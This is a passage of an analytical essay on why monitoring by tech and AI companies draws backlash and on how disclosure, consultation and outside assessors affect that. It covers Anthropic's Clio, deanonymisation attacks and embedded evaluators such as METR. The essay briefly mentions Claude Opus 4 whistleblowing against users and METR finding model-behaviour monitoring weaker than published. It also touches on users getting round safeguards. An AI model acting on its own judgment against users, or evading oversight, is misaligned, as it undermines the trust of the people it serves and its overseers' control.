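The record is also biased in the other direction. Famous controversies make monitoring look more vulnerable to public pressure than it is, because reporters write about monitoring that makes people angry. Email companies have compared attachments with lists of known abuse images for many years without much protest. And when a company ignores a week of complaints and keeps monitoring, reporters have no reason to write a second article.

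A researcher could correct some of this by listing every monitoring measure that a group of companies announced over several years, whether or not anyone objected, and checking what happened to each. That would give a fair picture of how often backlash leads to withdrawal, but it would miss the systems that companies never announced. The most promising sources on those are internal documents that emerge in court and the outside evaluators now working inside AI companies, if their agreements let them report on monitoring.

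### When the objectors are right

The model so far leaves out any benefit from backlash. Many of the objectors would say that backlash is how bad systems get caught, and in several of these cases they have a point. The Samaritans knew a great deal about people in distress, yet they released an app that could show a bully when someone was vulnerable. The people it was meant to protect saw the danger at once, and in its apology the charity accepted that it had to consult more widely than it had. The researchers who attacked Fable 5's hidden limits were also defending the ordinary expectation that users should be told when a tool won't do the job.

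Companies have good reason to want such criticism early. The people who design a monitoring system rarely suffer from its mistakes, so they may overlook them. Responding to an objection before launch also costs less than dealing with a lawsuit afterward.

Public anger follows what people can see, and harmful systems are often less visible. Anthropic was attacked after it tested its model and published the result, while companies whose models behaved the same way escaped criticism. Total Information Awareness had a name, a director and a budget that Congress could cut, but the work that outlived it was harder to inspect. Backlash is most useful when objectors can identify a specific harm and somebody can change the system to prevent it. The complaint about Samaritans Radar met both conditions, unlike many of the posts about Claude Opus 4.

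Even a justified backlash can end a project that might have been fixed. Critics of Samaritans Radar mainly objected that it monitored people without their consent. The charity could have searched only the tweets of people who opted in and let them choose which friends would receive the alerts. It promised to consult Twitter users but closed the app four months later, so nobody found out whether an opt-in version would have helped.

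## What kinds of disclosure and design reduce the backlash?

The evidence on how to reduce backlash is uneven because few organisations have tested whether a different design or a better explanation would have saved an unpopular measure. The strongest evidence is for telling people why a company acted against them, but it comes from public posts and student grades, not private chats. The evidence for consulting people beforehand and for limiting what a company may do with their data consists only of individual cases. Regularly published figures have probably achieved little so far because they leave out what critics most want to know. Outside assessors can uncover this information, though their findings may make people angrier.

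### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Much of the research uses Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community. Some moderators explain why they removed a post, and others remove it silently. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Only 18 per cent accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37 per cent did not understand the reason for it, and 29 per cent expressed some frustration. People who had read the community's rules or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. Users who received no explanation invented theories about how moderation worked, which made them more resentful.

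A survey like this can't show that explanations made users feel better, because communities that explain their decisions may also moderate more fairly. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) looked at behaviour instead, using 32 million Reddit posts. Users who got an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed, and explanations from people had no significant advantage over those from bots.

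That result suggests that explaining can take little effort. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion of the study among people who run online forums, one moderator complained that nobody has time to write to each offender and check whether they have corrected the post. Another participant suggested letting moderators pick a ready-made reason from a menu, which may be enough if explanations from bots work as well as those from people.

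*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million removal notices sent to 9.3 million Reddit users between 2021 and 2025. Notices from bots were followed by the most compliance and the least self-censorship, measured as an unusually sharp drop in posting. Notices from an account shared by a moderating team were followed by the most self-censorship. Detailed explanations seemed to reduce resistance after routine violations but could backfire after serious ones.

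The bots' advantage may come partly from communities using them for problems that are easy to correct, such as badly formatted titles. The findings on wording are also less solid than the size of the study suggests. The study tested 480 combinations of wording and circumstance, and only 33 still showed an effect after correcting for the number of tests.

Explanations may also influence people who see them given to others. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) compared users of two large communities who had seen an explanation for the removal of someone else's post with similar users who had not. Users who had seen one went on to post more, the opposite of a chilling effect, but the quality of their posts did not significantly improve. However, University of Florida researchers who studied about 10,000 Reddit users found that people wrote better posts after seeing others' posts removed.

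Unlike these studies, Kizilcec's 2016 experiment in *How Much Information?* chose at random which of 103 people on an online course got an explanation. Classmates marked each person's essay, and software adjusted the marks for harsh or unreliable markers. Some students saw only their grade, others also read how the software had adjusted it, and a third group saw the original marks as well. Kizilcec then combined the students' answers to questions about how fair and accurate the grading was into a trust score from 0 to 6.

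| What the student saw | Trust if the grade was lower than expected | Trust if the grade was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and how the software adjusted it | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| All of that and the original marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed students trusted the system most when they read how it worked, and least when they also saw the marks. Kizilcec suggests that the extra information either confused them or drew their attention from the fair procedure back to the bad result.

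The gap between disappointed and satisfied students disappeared in the middle group, but about two fifths of that change came from satisfied students trusting the system less. Their drop in trust may be chance, since each group had only 30 to 39 students and Kizilcec found no reliable effect among satisfied students. If it is real, a company that explains its monitoring to everybody might win over the people it has upset but make the rest slightly uneasy.

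### From posts and grades to private chats

These results apply best to people whose accounts a chatbot company has restricted or closed. Like Reddit users whose posts were removed, they know that something happened and want to know why. A participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that TikTok's notices cite the Community Guidelines but don't identify the rule the user broke. The user can press a button to appeal, but "what happens after that, you don't know". An AI company could avoid this with little effort by naming the rule, showing the flagged passage and reporting the result of the appeal.

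The research offers much less evidence about how people react to having their conversations read. A Reddit user has already published the post and objects only to its removal. Someone who learns that a stranger read a private conversation may object even if the stranger then did nothing, and explaining the outcome doesn't answer that objection. Police referrals differ even more from the cases in the research. Their consequences are far worse than a lost post, and a prompt notice could warn someone who is planning an attack.

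Delayed notice would solve part of this problem. American wiretap law generally requires notice to the target within 90 days of the end of the tap, unless a judge postpones it. A chatbot company could wait a few weeks and then tell users that a reviewer had read a conversation and closed the case. In the earlier invented example of ten million conversations, false alarms would trigger about 10,000 such messages. Many recipients would be angry, and some would write more guardedly afterward, so the notices would probably increase the backlash, at least at first. But recipients could also complain, which would give the company a reason to make fewer mistakes.

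### Asking before the launch

Apple announced its photo scanner as a finished design, whereas Anthropic worked with customers on its plan to let them keep the monitoring logs, and some publicly endorsed the result. Two cases are weak evidence, but it makes sense that people object less to a system they helped design.

Anthropic consulted more widely on Clio, a system that summarises what large numbers of people do with Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) report in *Clio* that experts on privacy, safety and civil liberties influenced how the company tested the system in different languages and how it explained the privacy protections. The experts also discussed the risk that governments would demand data. The paper mentions no feature that Anthropic dropped because of them, so it is hard to tell how much influence they had.

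### Clio's group summaries

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, lets the company learn how people use a chatbot without staff reading their conversations. When used for research, it works in five steps.

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups conversations whose numbers are close together. One group might contain people who want help with a CV.
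3. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations.
4. Claude writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again leaving out private details.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation.

Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group. According to the 2024 paper, the cost was about $49 for 100,000 conversations, a tiny fraction of the cost of paying people to read them.

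To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on known subjects. Clio put 94 per cent of them in the correct category out of 20, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a similar set about misconduct, such as making illegal drugs or cheating at university, its accuracy was 84 per cent. The researchers attribute the lower score partly to Claude's reluctance to write realistic examples of misconduct. They may be right, but unrealistic test examples leave Clio's accuracy least certain on the conversations that matter most for safety.

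To test privacy, the researchers followed 5,000 real conversations through the system. About 10 per cent of the originals contained information that could identify a person or a small group. After the first step, about 1.5 per cent of the summaries did, and none of the final group descriptions. An AI model made these judgments, and it had been right 98 per cent of the time on a separate test.

Clio has revealed misuse that nobody would notice in a single conversation, such as a spam operation in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. It has also shown that Anthropic's classifiers were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with job applications and Dungeons & Dragons players who had typed in their creatures' combat statistics. Anthropic can use such findings to improve the classifiers, so one form of monitoring can reduce the harm another does to innocent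 users.

But when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it removes several of the privacy protections. It drops the minimum group sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic needs to identify offenders' accounts to act against them. The reassuring privacy results therefore apply to Clio as a research tool, and quoting them to describe safety monitoring would be misleading.

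Tamkin and colleagues explain this difference clearly, but a user who reads only Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* could easily miss it. The page says Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations, a statement that applies to the study of general patterns.

Clio also couldn't replace the monitoring behind police referrals, which has to detect individual cases, such as one person planning an attack. Clio finds patterns across many conversations, and its designers say it is not useful for detecting a single case of extreme misuse.

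### Limits that a company can't quietly change

With Clio, an outside researcher who receives only group descriptions can't open a conversation, whatever the company's policy is, while only a rule restricts when the staff who investigate misuse can open one. Rules that limit monitoring to certain purposes probably do reduce opposition, since Germans were much more willing to accept scanning for the most serious crimes than for lesser ones. But a company can rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did with its help page on 30-day retention.

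Law can reinforce limits on how companies use data. EU data-protection law, for example, generally forbids a company to reuse personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one. Access logs also help if someone outside the company can see them. Under its June rule, Anthropic offered eligible business customers logs of access to their data, but the offer did not cover personal accounts, whose owners have to rely on the company's assurances.

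### Interviews without names

Removing people's names protects them much less than grouping their conversations. In December 2025, after redacting some details, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied the interviews with scientists, 24 of which mentioned published work. Using widely available AI models that could search the web, Li found the specific publication for six of them, for less than 50 cents per attempt. Some were dissertations, which have a single author, so those matches identified the person interviewed.

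*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) later examined all 1,250 interviews and confirmed 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. Wen and Li also created 822 artificial interviews based on real people, so that the right answers would be known. Hiding the names of people, places and organisations did not help much. In a sample of interviews that AI models had identified, at least one model still succeeded 85 per cent of the time. The people behind these interviews had all put information about themselves online, so ordinary users would probably be harder to find.

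Li contacted Anthropic a day after it released the interviews. The company replied that participants had consented to publication and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But its interviewer had told participants from the general workforce that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, which many people would take as a promise of anonymity. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own technical skills.

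Anthropic clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. Its terms for interviews completed after 23 March are more explicit. Anthropic now tells participants that it may share what they say with outside researchers or journalists, in line with the choices they make during the interview.

Stored chats have the same weakness. Over several months, a user may tell a chatbot far more about their job, home and health than they would in one interview, so a company that keeps conversations for safety reasons can't make them anonymous by deleting names.

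### Figures that leave out the mistakes

OpenAI publishes half-yearly figures on government requests and on its reports of child abuse material to NCMEC, as well as separate reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. Anthropic's Transparency Hub also covers government requests and child-safety reports, and adds the number of accounts banned, appeals received, and appeals that succeeded.

Successful appeals are the closest of these figures to an error rate, but a poor substitute for one. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts, 50 users appeal and ten win. The company could report that it reversed 1 per cent of its bans, while a critic could say that 20 per cent of appeals succeeded. Neither figure is the share of bans that were wrong, because many wrongly banned users don't appeal.

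OpenAI has promised more in its Community Safety Report, whose first edition will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo reports that it will explain how the company trains its systems to detect and respond to violence, and will include anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has not said which data. These would be the most useful:

- how many flags reviewers dismiss, and how many people's conversations they read in the process
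- how many police referrals lead to charges, to help for someone in a crisis, or to nothing
- how often managers overrule reviewers who want to alert the police
- how many dangerous users the company missed and learned about later
- how many conversations the software checked, with comparable figures for earlier periods.

OpenAI already has most of this information or could easily collect it. The police may not tell the company what came of a referral, but it could at least report how often they do.

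Missed cases are the hardest to count. In the earlier example, 100 of ten million conversations were dangerous and the classifier missed ten of them. Staff searching at random would have to read about a million unflagged conversations to find one of those ten, which would be much more intrusive than the monitoring itself. A company could instead plant made-up dangerous conversations in the system and publish the share that its software and reviewers catch.

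### Assessors inside the companies

A company that tests itself this way can choose easy examples, so outsiders would be better placed to design the test. Some now have the access they would need. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

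OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

On 20 October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

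The monitoring presumably covered what the models do, not what users type. The finding is still relevant because a company chooses what to publish in both cases. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since details of how monitoring fails can help people evade it. Even so, the public got too favourable a picture, and only someone who had seen the unpublished material could point that out.

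Redactions can also remove important evidence. On 5 November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

Clio's privacy audit shows that the value of a check also depends on what the company asks the assessors to look for. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR used Clio to study about 250,000 conversations each. Before publishing the group summaries, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the specialists could not identify any users, but they did link one group to a popular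 open-source program. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

The Imperial team worked from finished summaries, so it could not test whether someone could interfere with the system before the summaries were produced. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical chats. An attacker who knew a few facts about a person and could add conversations to the pool recovered private medical details in up to 65 per cent of cases. The attack succeeded less often when the pool was very large.

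Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, partly because an outsider would not know a study's research question or when it was collecting conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that more people will know these things as Anthropic gives more researchers access, and that an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one. Anthropic may well be right about the risk in the pilot, but its audit can't settle the question because the auditors were not looking for this kind of attack.

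The researchers chose Clio because Anthropic had documented it well enough for them to copy. They didn't test similar systems at other companies because those companies have published less about them. Anthropic attracted criticism partly because it had been open, as it did with the whistleblowing results for Claude Opus 4.

The organisations now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI mainly study how AI models behave. They are better equipped to tell whether monitoring misses attacks than whether it treats innocent users fairly. Neither company has announced a similar arrangement with a civil-liberties group. When an assessor reads real conversations to check the reviewers' work, one more stranger sees them, which is another reason to use invented conversations where possible.

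### Help for abusers, figures for show and persuasive explanations

Companies often refuse to give details because abusers would read them too. This is a good reason to withhold exact thresholds and the phrases that trigger a classifier, but not the number of false alarms, which would not help anyone evade detection. In its pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic published most of what it found about how people tried to misuse Claude and withheld descriptions of how users got round its safeguards. It redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups in each study. If Anthropic can separate harmful details from useful information that precisely for researchers, it can probably do the same in reports on its monitoring.

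Figures can also be mainly for show. OpenAI's total of more than 200 referrals does not measure how many attacks they prevented. A figure is more useful if a bad result would count against the company, such as the share of referrals that police dismissed as groundless. Companies have reason not to volunteer such figures, so regulators or assessors may have to require them.

A more serious objection is that good presentation can win acceptance for a measure that people ought to refuse. The disappointed students in Kizilcec's study trusted the grading more after reading a short explanation that did not change their grades. They might have trusted it just as much if the software had been making the grades less accurate. A smaller backlash may therefore mean only that the company has explained the measure more persuasively.

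Disclosure gives people some protection against this if it is detailed enough for experts to find faults and early enough for the company to change course. Apple's technical papers met both conditions. They helped critics oppose the scanner, which was a failure from Apple's point of view but is what disclosure should do. People who believe that nobody should search private messages without suspicion may already understand the system well, so a clearer explanation gives them no reason to change their minds.

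A company that wants to show it is not just promoting its monitoring could say in advance what would make it stop monitoring. It might promise to suspend a classifier if reviewers dismissed more than a certain share of its flags, or to shut down a scanner if a government demanded that it search for something new. Apple promised in 2021 to refuse such demands, but did not promise to shut down the scanner if it was forced to comply.
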